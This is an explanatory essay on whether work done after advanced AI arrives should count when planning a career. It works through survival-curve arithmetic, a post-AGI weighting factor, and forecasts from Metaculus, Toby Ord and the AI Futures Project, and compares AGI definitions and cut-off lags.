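# Does work done after advanced AI arrives count? Valuing careers when AI timelines are short

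## What the question is and why career planners ask it

Some people choose a career mainly for the good they can do with it. They compare careers by estimating what each would accomplish over a whole working life, most of which lies ten, twenty or thirty years ahead. Advanced AI makes that estimate much harder. If machines soon do nearly everything a trained person can do, the later decades of a career might accomplish very little, and the years spent preparing for them would be wasted. A common shortcut is to count work done after that point as worth nothing. The accuracy of this shortcut matters most to people who have not started working yet.

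A graduate in 2026 who wants to reduce the risks from AI can look now for a junior job in AI policy or AI safety (research into keeping AI systems from causing serious harm). Or she can start a PhD, finish in about six years, and look for a better job then. Six years is realistic. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a range of three to seven years depending on the country. *Which jobs best advance your career?*, from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers that do good, reports that most American PhD students take longer than seven. The 80,000 Hours guide also describes Bilal Chughtai, who faced a similar choice and left a cosmology PhD after one week. He took a job that improved his programming, studied machine learning on the side, went through a series of fellowships and reached a research post at Google DeepMind in less time than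 the doctorate would have taken. Several years later he applied for PhDs again, in machine learning, so his story isn't an argument against PhDs in general.

### The reasoning and its vocabulary

People who plan this way usually estimate a job's expected value. They list the ways the future could go, give each a probability, and estimate how much good the job would do in each. Then they multiply each estimate by its probability and add the results. Suppose a year of policy work in 2034 would do 10 units of good if advanced AI has not arrived by then and none if it has. If the graduate thinks the two cases are equally likely, she counts that year as 5 units. The units are arbitrary, since she only needs them to compare one plan with another.

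*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, described it in an interview the organization recorded in May 2026 as a digital worker that could take on almost any job a person can do virtually. Definitions differ, and some are much easier to meet than others.

*Transformative AI* is AI whose effects change civilisation, whatever range of tasks it can do. One such effect would be medical advances that drastically extend healthy life, a possibility discussed in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* from the research group Forethought. AI could meet some definitions of AGI well before it changed the world this much.

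A person's *AI timelines* are the probabilities she gives to different arrival dates for advanced AI. Todd works with three scenarios: AGI between 2028 and 2030, a slower course in which AI takes over AI research only in the early 2030s, and a plateau that could last several decades. Someone who gives each scenario a one-in-three chance has roughly stated her timelines, but just saying "2030" leaves out most of what a career plan needs.

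*Career capital* is whatever puts a person in a better position to do good later. 80,000 Hours' *Career capital* lists skills, connections, credentials, character and enough savings to live on for a while. Its example is public speaking, which a person can use for decades if she learns it at 22 and hardly at all if she learns it a year before retirement. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry on career capital gives the rule of thumb that its value is roughly proportional to the working time that remains. If work after AGI counts for nothing, AGI reduces the value of training just as early retirement on an unknown date would.

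*Neglectedness* is how little work a problem already receives. 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide work to reduce the risks from AI, far fewer than work on climate change or global health, so one more person probably adds more there. In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, 80,000 Hours claims that choosing the right problem could raise a person's impact more than a hundredfold. This is its own estimate, and a bold one, but it helps explain why people with no background in AI consider moving into the field.

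### A career as a sum

The name 80,000 Hours comes from a calculation in the organization's *Why read this guide?*: 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. On this view, a career's value is the sum of the good done in each of its 40 years.

Income usually peaks in a person's forties or fifties, at more than double its level at 25, according to 80,000 Hours' guide to career capital. Researchers and other creative workers tend to peak between 30 and 60, when they produce several times as many important works a year as they did at 25. A person's odds of reaching the US Congress are over four times higher in their sixties than in their thirties. Income and publications are loose proxies for doing good, but all three measures suggest that people accomplish more later in their careers. Somebody who is 22 in 2026 turns 40 in 2044 and 50 in 2054. If her career follows the usual pattern, short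 AI timelines make the value of her most productive years uncertain.

Her total therefore depends on when AGI arrives, what a year of her work is worth before it, what the same year is worth after it, and how much training raises her output. A short formula holds all of these:

**V = Σ [ a(t) × S(t) + w × a(t) × (1 − S(t)) ]**

Here V is the value of the career, and the sum runs over its working years. The term a(t) is the value her output t years from now would have in a world without AGI. The survival probability S(t) is the chance that AGI has not arrived by then. The weight w is the value of a year of work after AGI divided by the value of the same year's work before it. Each year contributes her output times the chance that AGI has not arrived, plus w times her output times the chance that it has.

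The expression inside the brackets simplifies to a(t) × [w + (1 − w) × S(t)]. If w is 0, each year counts in proportion to the chance that AGI has not yet arrived. If w is 1, S(t) drops out and timelines make no difference to the total. For values in between, a year always counts for at least w times its ordinary value, however likely AGI becomes. The graduate's 10-unit year in 2034, which was worth 5 units at even odds with w at 0, is worth 6 if w is 0.2. The value of w can exceed 1 if a year's work would do more good after AGI than before. Using a single w is crude, because the first year after AGI may look nothing like the twentieth.

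Training lowers a(t) at first and raises it later. 80,000 Hours' guide gives a simple example with a five-year horizon. A person who spends one year making herself 30% more productive for the next four gives up 1 year of output and gains 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 years' worth, so she comes out slightly ahead.

That sum leaves out the chance that AGI arrives during the five years. Suppose, using invented odds, that AGI certainly won't arrive in the training year, and that the chance it still hasn't arrived in each of the next four years is 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%. With w = 0, those four years count as 3 years, the gain shrinks to 0.9, and the training is no longer worthwhile. With w = 0.5, they count as 3.5 years, the gain is 1.05, and the training is worthwhile again. The break-even point is w = 1/3. Two people who agree on every forecast and on what the training does for her could still give opposite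 advice because they disagree about w.

### Where the question came up

Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, put the question to career planners in early 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. He posted a first version in his *Quick takes* in February and the full post on 22 March. In the full post, *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, Lawsen (2023) argued that a person's fit for a particular PhD should influence the decision far more than any estimate of when AGI will arrive. He also warned against treating the median of a forecast as the arrival date. For the sake of argument, he assumed that all work after AGI is useless, which he called very unlikely, and found that a career would still keep 45% of its value after a six-year delay.

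Tristan Cook objected in the comments that this did not support the title. Most estimates of AGI timelines had shortened over the previous few years, so the best number of people doing PhDs had plausibly fallen, and Cook suggested requiring a stronger personal fit before starting one. Lawsen replied that different timelines do not change the expected value of the options very much, whereas fit can change it a great deal. Both could be right, since fit may decide the question for most people while shorter timelines still change the decision for those who find it close.

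Todd joined the discussion on 31 March and complained that the calculation gave every year before AGI the same value. Lawsen replied the next day that he had left out many other things too, several of which pushed the other way. The first he listed was that work after AGI "likely isn't worth 0", especially on definitions like those of Metaculus, though he didn't suggest another figure. Metaculus, a forecasting website, settles each question by written conditions, which an AI system might meet while people still had plenty of useful work to do.

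### Why it presses now

Less than a year later, in February 2024, 80,000 Hours was still worried that many of its readers were making the opposite mistake, undervaluing career capital and looking too hard for immediate impact. Expectations about AI have changed a good deal since. In the May 2026 interview, Todd said that the length of the tasks AI can do may be growing as much as eightfold a year. He also cited Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, who gives a 60% chance that AI will be able to do AI research and development by itself by the end of 2028. According to Tom Reed's summary of another 2026 interview, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could arrive within two to three years. A six-year PhD started this autumn would end in 2032, after both of those dates.

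Clark and Irving could easily be wrong, and Todd includes the decades-long plateau in his scenarios. But a graduate who gives Clark and Irving's view even a modest probability has to decide what her work in the 2030s would be worth if they are right.

Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, described two views of a career in 2026 that lead to very different plans. In "normal-mode" planning, a person earns about two "impact points" a year for thirty years or more, perhaps rising gently with seniority, so it is reasonable to spend a few low-impact years at the start earning credentials. In "superintelligence mode", a handful of critical periods account for most of what a career achieves, and nobody can reliably predict when they will come. He compares these periods to March 2020, when some of the people who mattered most in the early response to COVID-19 had spent years on pandemic plans,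 while others had no special preparation but were in the right position and reacted quickly. Wildeford considers a six-year PhD perfectly defensible in normal mode and close to insane in superintelligence mode. He thinks AI could fully automate AI research in around four years, and puts the chance of this within one year at about 10%.

The formula can represent either picture, because a(t) does not have to be smooth. Wildeford argues for haste because the next one to four years may count for far more than ordinary years. That could be true even if later work kept much of its value, so his argument does not require w to be zero. One of the outcomes he lists for the years after superintelligence is that people still have much more to do.

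A career with a few decisive periods does not always favour starting work at once. In its guide, 80,000 Hours expects the most consequential moments to come when companies deploy truly advanced systems or governments sign key treaties, and it advises people to get into the best possible position before then. A new graduate with no standing may be able to do very little at such a moment. Training could be worth a great deal to her if it ends in time, but almost nothing if it ends a year late. A one-year master's is therefore a very different gamble from a six-year PhD, even though both mean training before starting work.

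## The simplest model: only work done before AGI counts

Setting w to 0 reduces the formula for a career's value to V = Σ a(t) × S(t). This probably gives far too little weight to work done after AGI, but the result depends only on the forecast and the shape of the career, so the arithmetic is easy to check.

### The calculation from 2023

Lawsen took his probabilities from a Metaculus forecast as it stood in early 2023. The forecasters gave a 9% chance that the event had already happened and a 41% chance that it would happen after January 2029, six years away. Someone planning a career can ignore the first case, which leaves 91 percentage points. Of these, 41 fall after January 2029, so a six-year delay leaves 41/91 of the value, which is Lawsen's figure of 45%. The delay would still be worthwhile if it made the person more than about 2.2 times as effective (91/41).

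The forecast is now outdated, and it predicted when Metaculus's written conditions would be met, not when AGI in any fuller sense would arrive. Even in 2023, Lawsen warned readers not to take it at face value, because he thought nobody could predict this kind of event reliably. He doubted that work done after AGI would be useless. He also rejected the idea that a PhD student produces nothing for six years, and compared a PhD to an entry-level research job. One of his examples was Collin Burns, who in the second year of his PhD wrote a paper that Lawsen thought should count for something.

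Even assuming that the forecast is right, that work done after AGI is worthless and that the six years produce nothing, the 45% figure is wrong for most careers.

### One payoff or many

The chance that AGI has not arrived by year six is 41/91, or about 45%. This is the right number to multiply by if a person's work pays off all at once in year six. For example, a report that takes a researcher six years and matters only on the day it comes out has 45% of the expected value it would have in a world without AGI.

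Most people's work pays off a little each year. Somebody who starts in 2029 instead of 2023 loses the work of 2023 to 2028 and keeps whatever she does afterwards, for as long as AGI holds off. If her output is the same every year, the comparison is between two areas under the survival curve:

**Share kept after a delay of d years = (area under S(t) from year d to retirement) ÷ (area under S(t) from year 0 to retirement)**

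The area under the curve is the number of working years she can expect to have before AGI.

This gives the same answer as 41/91 in one special case, when the chance that AGI arrives in the coming year, given that it hasn't arrived yet, never changes. This kind of risk is called a *hazard*. With a constant hazard h, S(t) = e^(−ht). The area after year d is e^(−hd)/h and the whole area is 1/h, so the share kept is e^(−hd), which equals S(d). A person who gets to year six without AGI then has the same prospects she had at the start, so she loses out from the delay only if AGI arrives before year six. Lawsen's figure would be right for a stream of work only if the risk stayed at about 12% a year and the career went on forever.

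The Metaculus forecasters thought that if AGI didn't come fairly soon, it might well take a long time. They gave a 41% chance to AGI arriving after January 2029 and an 11% chance to it arriving after 2050. Their numbers therefore imply that a world without AGI in January 2029 would have a 27% chance (11/41) of still being without it in 2050. If the risk had stayed at 12% a year, that chance would have been 6%. The later years of a career are therefore worth more under the Metaculus forecast than under a constant 12% risk.

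Lawsen quoted enough of the forecast for a reader to redo the sum. S(t) starts at 0.91 in January 2023, falls to 0.75 by August 2024, 0.50 by July 2027 and 0.41 by January 2029, and ends at 0.11 in January 2050. The values between these dates have to be guessed, for example by joining the points with straight lines or by assuming a constant hazard within each period, which puts the curve slightly below the lines.

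| Period | Length in years | S(t), start to end | Area, straight lines | Area, constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to August 2024 | 1.58 | 0.91 to 0.75 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| August 2024 to July 2027 | 2.92 | 0.75 to 0.50 | 1.82 | 1.80 |
| July 2027 to January 2029 | 1.50 | 0.50 to 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| January 2029 to January 2050 | 21.00 | 0.41 to 0.11 | 5.46 | 4.79 |
| Whole period (before rounding) | 27.00 | 0.91 to 0.11 | 9.28 | 8.58 |

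With straight lines, the share kept is 5.46/9.28, or 0.59. With a constant hazard in each period, it is 4.79/8.58, or 0.56. Removing the 9% chance that the event had already happened scales both areas equally, so it doesn't change these shares. A six-year delay would therefore have kept 56% to 59% of the value of a career ending in 2050. To make up for the loss, it would have had to make the person 1.7 to 1.8 times as effective, rather than 2.2 times.

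Someone who knew in January 2023 that AGI hadn't arrived could expect 9.4 to 10.2 more working years without it before 2050. She had only a 45% chance of reaching January 2029 without AGI, but if she did, she could then expect another 11.7 to 13.3 such years, even though she would be six years closer to retirement.

Part of the loss would occur even if AGI never came. A person who retires in 2050 and starts six years late works 21 years instead of 27, so she would keep 78% of her career's value. On the 2023 forecast, the prospect of AGI lowers that to between 56% and 59%. Giving work done after AGI some value raises the figure again, to about 65% when w is 0.2.

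### Two forecasts from 2026

In March 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord published his probabilities for transformative AI in *Broad Timelines*. He defines it as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, with a 10% chance that it arrives within three years, about 20% within five, and a 10% chance that it takes more than a hundred. He chose this threshold because he wants to know the deadline for work on AI to have its effect, and he expects plans that come to fruition afterwards to be "significantly disrupted". This is a weaker claim than w = 0, which treats later work as worthless, but his forecast still suits that assumption better than a forecast of when AI will pass a set of tests.

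After his book *The Precipice* came out, Ord applied this reasoning to his own work and thought he had no time to write another. A book would take about five years to have a real impact, because he would have to plan it, find a publisher, write it, wait for publication and then wait at least another year for it to influence anyone. On his probabilities, there is a 1 in 5 chance that AGI arrives before then, so the book keeps 80% of the value he would otherwise expect. He now thinks he gave the argument too much weight. A five-year project has to be only 1.25 times as good as an equally certain payoff today to make up for the risk.

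The 80% figure applies only if all of the book's influence comes in year five. But people usually keep reading a book after that, and if only influence before transformative AI counts, each later year needs its own discount. If the book's influence were spread evenly over the ten years after year five, it would keep about 60% of its value on Ord's curve. Ord seems comfortable with discounts of this size. In an interview recorded in July 2026 (Wiblin, 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*), he kept his median at 2038 and said that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value. He thinks this loss is easily outweighed if the project would otherwise do ten times as much good.

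Such projects may not be rare. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains their best about half the time after they account for AI timelines, because a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. His guess also includes the extra value of working on a problem while few others do. That value favours starting early, and in some cases it matters more than the risk of being late.

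Daniel Kokotajlo expects advanced AI much sooner. He leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. Ord reports his forecast for AI that can match or beat the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. Kokotajlo gave it a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next term, 13% in the one after and 24% later. He also gave it a 10% chance of arriving within a year and a 10% chance of taking more than 25 years. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives his median as December 2030. On his forecast, a book that takes five years keeps a little under half its value.

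The next table applies both forecasts, and the one from 2023, to a 40-year career that starts six years late. The ranges come from joining the quoted points in the same two ways as before. Where a forecast's last point falls before retirement, the lower figure assumes that S(t) keeps falling at the same hazard, and the higher figure assumes that it stays level. The last column shows the result of treating the median as the date of arrival.

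| Forecast | Median | Chance of no arrival within six years | Share of career kept | Share kept if the median were the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, early 2023 | July 2027 | 45% | 60–64% | 0% |
| Ord, March 2026 | 2038 | about 75% | 73–75% | 50% |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | December 2030 | about 42% | 53–57% | 0% |
| No AGI during the career | none | 100% | 85% | 85% |

On Kokotajlo's numbers, S(6), the chance that AGI has not arrived by year six, again understates the share of its value that a delayed career keeps. On Ord's numbers, the two figures nearly coincide, because his long tail raises the value of a late start and retirement lowers it by about as much. For somebody with 27 working years left instead of 40, the share kept on Ord's curve drops to 66% or 67%, well below the S(6) of 75%. Using S(6) as a shortcut can therefore be too pessimistic for a young person who thinks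 that AI will either come soon or take decades, and too optimistic for an older person who thinks it is probably some way off.

It could also be too optimistic for someone who expects the risk to keep rising. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines* gave a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. That implies a risk of about 11% a year in the first half of the period and 15% in the second. If the risk kept rising, a late start would keep less than S(6). But the commenter didn't give figures beyond five years, and a slower decline after that could reverse the result.

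The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median about a year and a half earlier, after AI had improved at programming faster than the group expected. If the later part of his curve moved by the same amount, the chance of no arrival within six years of March 2026 would fall from 42% to about 35%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's forecasts slightly again. It also clarified that they now assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. A career planner who thinks governments might slow it down should use a later curve.

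### Why planning on the median date misleads

On the forecast with a median AGI date of December 2030, starting six years late keeps more than half the value of a 40-year career, even with w at 0. This is because half of the probability lies after the median, and in these forecasts much of it lies many years after. A graduate who hears the median might instead plan as though AGI will arrive that month. She would then count every year before it in full and every year after it as zero, so a PhD that ends in 2032 would look pointless.

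Counting working years gives the same result. On Ord's curve, a 40-year career contains an average of 20 or 21 years before transformative AI, although the median arrival date is only 12 years away. On Kokotajlo's, it contains about nine or ten, although his median was less than five years away. The average exceeds the median in both cases because AI could arrive decades after the median date but only a few years before it.

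Relying on the median can also make people too relaxed. Someone who accepts Ord's median of 2038 and needs ten years to reach a senior government post might think she has two years to spare. But on Ord's curve, the chance that transformative AI arrives before she gets the job is more than 40%.

Ord thinks that most people who hear "4 years" understand something like three to five, but Kokotajlo's view was that AGI might arrive next year or might take more than 25 years. Ord also warns against planning only for the most likely period. On Kokotajlo's numbers, that was the next presidential term, but a plan that works only if AGI arrives in that term would have a 65% chance of failing.

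The most likely year is even less useful than the median, and people often confuse the two. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that the AI he was forecasting would exist by then. The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared the most likely year in its old forecast with a median from its new one, which exaggerated how much the group had changed its mind. Some also wrongly implied that the group had once been confident of 2027.

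Medians also move a lot. Kokotajlo's was 2027 from late 2022 until January 2025, then moved to 2028, and was 2030 by November 2025. His colleague Eli Lifland had a median of 2060 in 2021, 2032 at the end of 2024 and 2035 a year later. A student who started a six-year PhD in 2021 and trusted Lifland's median would have expected 33 years of useful work after finishing, but by the end of 2024 she would have expected only five.

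Lawsen argued that the unreliability of such forecasts is a reason to spread the probability more widely, over both earlier and later dates. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project did something similar in August 2026 when he forecast when AI will take over programming at the leading AI companies. The group's model gave him a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was overconfident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. His change nearly doubles the chance that programmers at those companies still have work to do in 2035, from just over 10% to 20%. With w at 0, a career that starts late gets all its value from later years in which AI hasn't yet taken over, so its value depends heavily on the probability of late dates, which the median doesn't show.

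## What the forecast date measures: Metaculus definitions and other thresholds

Forecasters usually estimate the *arrival date*, the day when an AI system first meets a written definition. A career planner cares about the *cut-off date*, the day after which a particular kind of human work loses most of its present effect. The cut-off date differs between jobs, since AI may replace programmers well before it replaces the officials who negotiate treaties. Lawsen's figure of 45% for a six-year delay used an arrival date as if it were a cut-off date. The gap between the two dates depends on the definition the forecast uses.

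### The weaker Metaculus question

Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI, one about the first "weakly general" AI system and one about the first "general" one. Lawsen didn't name the question he used, but its median of July 2027 suggests it was the weaker one. In July 2023, a few months after his post, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gave the weaker question's median as January 2026. The stronger question's median is November 2030 even now, after three more years of fast progress.

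The weaker question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened in January 2020. It requires a single system to pass four tests that a typical graduate would find easy. The original wording is on an old Metaculus page, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. The title has since become more modest, but later descriptions give the same tests.

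One criterion is a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for a program that judges can't tell from a person in typed conversation. Passing would show that AI can imitate a person for the length of a chat, but it would be little evidence that the AI could do that person's job, and an employer may not care whether it sounds human. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, people who talked for five minutes with both a human and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took the AI for the human 73% of the time, though a stricter judge might require longer conversations.

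The system must also score at least 90% on a Winograd test, which checks whether it can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. For example, in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy. Almost all office work requires this ability, but every office job requires other abilities too.

The system must also pass the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, by reading the questions from pictures of the pages and matching a student at the 75th percentile, which meant a score of 600 in 2016. Today's leading models can do much harder mathematics, so an employer would learn nothing new from a pass. But the training data must contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Data drawn from much of the internet probably contains more, so the strongest systems might not qualify on a strict reading.

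The last test is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game from 1984. The system has to explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play, using only the screen and the normal controls. This is the closest of the four tests to starting a new job, because the system must learn something unfamiliar from limited practice, but the game has fixed rules and mistakes harm nobody. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, the best OpenAI model scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar game environments with the standard software around it, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. This makes it more plausible that a current model could learn the Atari game, though the tests are different.

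Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports a claim by Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI, that only the game has yet to be passed. This evidence is secondhand, and it credits a different model with passing each of the other three tests (GPT-4.5, GPT-3 and GPT-4). Metaculus requires one integrated system rather than a collection of specialised programs. Such a system could, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem and describe its progress in the game.

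Neither Metaculus question had resolved by October 2026. To settle the weaker one, someone must demonstrate a qualifying system, or its developers must credibly state that it would qualify. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote. The official date would be the day the system's abilities first became public, so the question could resolve to a date that has already passed. In the latest Metaculus figures, from October, a quarter of the probability lies before 23 September 2026. Some of this may come from old forecasts that nobody has revised, but it also fits the view that a qualifying system already exists.

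The median is now 3 September 2027, about two months later than when Lawsen looked at it in early 2023. In between, it moved to January 2026, then to April 2027 (as of August 2025) and June 2028 (as of June 2026, in Metaculus' figures). AI improved a great deal over the same period, so the forecasters were probably responding partly to doubts about whether anyone would run the tests and how strictly judges would interpret them. Those doubts have almost no bearing on a career. If the three easier tests really have been passed, people have kept doing plenty of useful work since, so the weaker question provides a poor cut-off date.

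### The stronger question

The other question also requires one system to pass four tests, but these are harder, and only some humans could complete them all. Manifold's prediction market *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies this question.

The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to identify it as a machine. Passing would be better evidence that it can do remote work than passing a five-minute test, because a system that can do this could probably take part competently in a long meeting. It might still be unable to run a project for a year. Success in five-minute tests doesn't show that AI is close to passing this one, because the judges have longer to look for the odd mistakes that only machines make.

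Another condition requires the system to assemble a detailed model car, a 1:8 scale Ferrari or equivalent, from written instructions. This is the only one of the eight tests that involves physical work. A pass would suggest that robots could do some skilled manual jobs, but one successful demonstration is enough to pass, so it wouldn't show that the robots were reliable or cheap.

The remaining conditions are an exam and a programming test. The system has to score at least 75% in each subject and 90% on average on a large multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. It also has to solve 90% of a set of programming problems like those used in job interviews on the first attempt. Leading models are already very good at both kinds of problem. But answering exam questions on law doesn't show that a system can advise a client, and interview problems are much shorter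 than most real software projects.

The model car requirement is probably the main obstacle, since robotics has progressed more slowly than language models. If so, the stronger question could stay open for years after AI has taken over most work done at a computer. Between June and October 2026, the question's median forecast nevertheless moved from February 2033 to November 2030.

### Thresholds chosen for their consequences

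Many other definitions of AGI are in use, and METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, lists several. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, Google DeepMind has five levels of AGI, and one economic definition sets a target of $100 billion. People also announce AGI without defining it. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, declared on 6 September 2026 that AGI had arrived, and that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

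Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can see it clearly from the valley, but once they are in the mist they can't agree on where it starts. He therefore forecasts transformative AI instead, and gives three examples: AI that could take over if it were misaligned (had goals its makers didn't intend), AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress.

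A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that these three examples differ a lot and are no easier to recognise than AGI, since people could argue for years about whether AI was capable of taking over. Ord agreed that the three could happen at different times, but he knew of no precise definition that would give him the deadline for work on AI. If he forecast the year in which AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, he would still need a second forecast of how that year relates to the real deadline. He might also spend most of his effort on the last 1% of jobs, some of which people may keep for legal or personal reasons.

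Other readers of his essay disagreed about how far apart the markers could be. One thought it plausible that AI capable of taking over would come years after the other two, because AI might do most paid work under light supervision and still lack some important kind of thinking. Another replied that this couldn't last. If AI had made half of humanity unemployable and doubled the rate of progress, huge numbers of AI systems would be doing AI research, and AI far beyond human ability would soon follow. They differed on whether AI can do most jobs before it can do original research. If it can, a single date for "transformative AI" could be wrong by years for someone whose work concerns only one of the three markers.

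Some people forecast the automation of AI research directly, since AI that improves itself without human help could speed up everything else. *Timelines to what?*, a 2026 post, gives rough figures based on the views of the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt: a 25% chance of full automation by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031. A narrower milestone is the "Automated Coder" in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Those engineers would have little useful work left after that date, but someone who drafts AI legislation might still have years of it.

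*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) has the most demanding definition here. A commercially available system must beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces. Such a system would threaten nearly all desk work, so the cut-off for many desk jobs could come well before it arrives.

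The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and a median year of 2050 if the panel does agree by then. Combining the two medians gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so the unconditional median is later than 2050, the year people are likely to quote. The date also depends on when the panel agrees, which might be some time after the system appears.

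| Threshold | Latest forecast |
|---|---|
| Weaker question, Metaculus | Median September 2027; middle half of the probability from September 2026 to November 2029 |
| Stronger question, Metaculus | Median November 2030; middle half from March 2028 to October 2036 |
| Full automation of AI research, Greenblatt's view in *Timelines to what?* | Median March 2031; 25% by September 2028 |
| Transformative AI, Ord | Median 2038 |
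| Better than top professionals at nearly all desk work, Forecasting Research Institute | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if it happens by then |

The first and last rows come from different people forecasting different events, so the gap of more than twenty years between them doesn't show how much these forecasters disagree about AI. Someone could consistently accept both dates. Wording also matters in surveys of AI researchers. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* points out that the surveys have separate questions about automating every task and every occupation, and that the answers about tasks have received far more publicity. A reader who sees only one of these results can easily mistake it for the experts' general view of when AGI will arrive.

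### Adding a lag

The simplest way to turn an arrival date into a cut-off date is to add a lag:

**Cut-off date = arrival date + lag**

With a lag of L years, work done t years from now still counts if AI has not arrived by year t − L. The chance of this is S(t − L), which is 100% for the first L years if AI hasn't already arrived. The next table applies three lags to the forecast from early 2023. The career still ends in January 2050, and the other assumptions are unchanged.

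| Lag | Chance that a project paying off once, after six years, is in time | Useful years if she starts at once | Useful years if she starts six years late | Share of career kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 9.4–10.2 | 5.3–6.0 | 56–59% |
| 3 years | 68–69% | 12.0–12.8 | 6.5–7.2 | 54–57% |
| 8 years | 100% | 16.2–16.7 | 10.2–10.7 | 63–64% |

If a project has a single payoff and there is no lag, that payoff must be worth about 2.2 times as much as an equally certain payoff today. A three-year lag reduces this to about 1.5 times, and with an eight-year lag there is no risk left to make up for.

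Surprisingly, in a steady career, a three-year lag slightly lowers the share of value that someone keeps if she trains for six years before starting work. The lag makes the first three years safe, but she spends all of them in training. It adds about 2.6 useful years if she starts work at once and only about 1.3 if she trains first. Even an eight-year lag lowers the improvement she needs from training only slightly, from 1.7 or 1.8 times to about 1.6 times. So a planner who discovers that her forecast was about an easy milestone has good reason to take on more slow projects, but much less reason to change her mind about a long period of training that produces nothing until it ends.

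Metaculus forecasts give a rough guide to how long the lag might be. Forecasters expect the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after weak AGI, with a 50% chance that the gap is between 8 months and almost ten years. Superintelligence is a plausible cut-off for many kinds of work, and on these figures lags of three years and eight years are both realistic. However, only 357 forecasters have answered this question, and they are guessing about something with no precedent.

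Forecasts on another Metaculus question suggest that AGI wouldn't end human work at once. The median forecast is that 39.7% of the US population will be employed five years after AGI, compared with roughly 60% in recent years. Only 28 people have answered, and their forecasts vary widely. The employment rate also doesn't measure how much good people do in their jobs or how much they earn.

The choice of question matters as much as the lag. A project that starts in October 2026 and pays off in October 2032 has a less than 25% chance of being in time if the cut-off date comes from the weaker Metaculus question. With the stronger question, the chance is about 40%, or about 60% if the cut-off is three years after that question's arrival date.

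A fixed lag is crude because the lag may depend on how AI arrives. If AI research speeds up suddenly, the cut-off might follow within months, whereas slow progress could give people many years to adapt. A careful planner would use a separate probability distribution for the lag, but even a rough guess is better than implicitly assuming zero.

### When the cut-off comes first

The lag can also be negative. Suppose a government settles its rules for AI companies in 2028, and the stronger question resolves in 2031, when a robot builds the model car. A person who wanted to influence those rules would have run out of time three years before the question resolved, so a correct forecast of the 2031 date wouldn't have helped her.

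On the 2023 forecast, a cut-off two years before the arrival date lowers the chance that a six-year project is in time from 45% to between 40% and 42%. There was also more than a one-in-five chance that this cut-off had already passed by January 2023, in which case even a project started immediately would have been too late.

*Timelines to what?* argues that people should ask when the most important decisions about AI will be made, and should expect them to be spread over many years. Some have probably been made already. Others will come around the time AI first becomes powerful enough to threaten human survival, and if people survive that period, they will still have to decide how to use AI's abilities. In a conversation the post reports, Greenblatt put about 15% of the total importance of these decisions before 2029, 25% in 2029 to 2032, 20% in 2033 to 2036 and 40% later. The halfway point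 is around the end of 2034, nearly four years after his median forecast for the automation of AI research.

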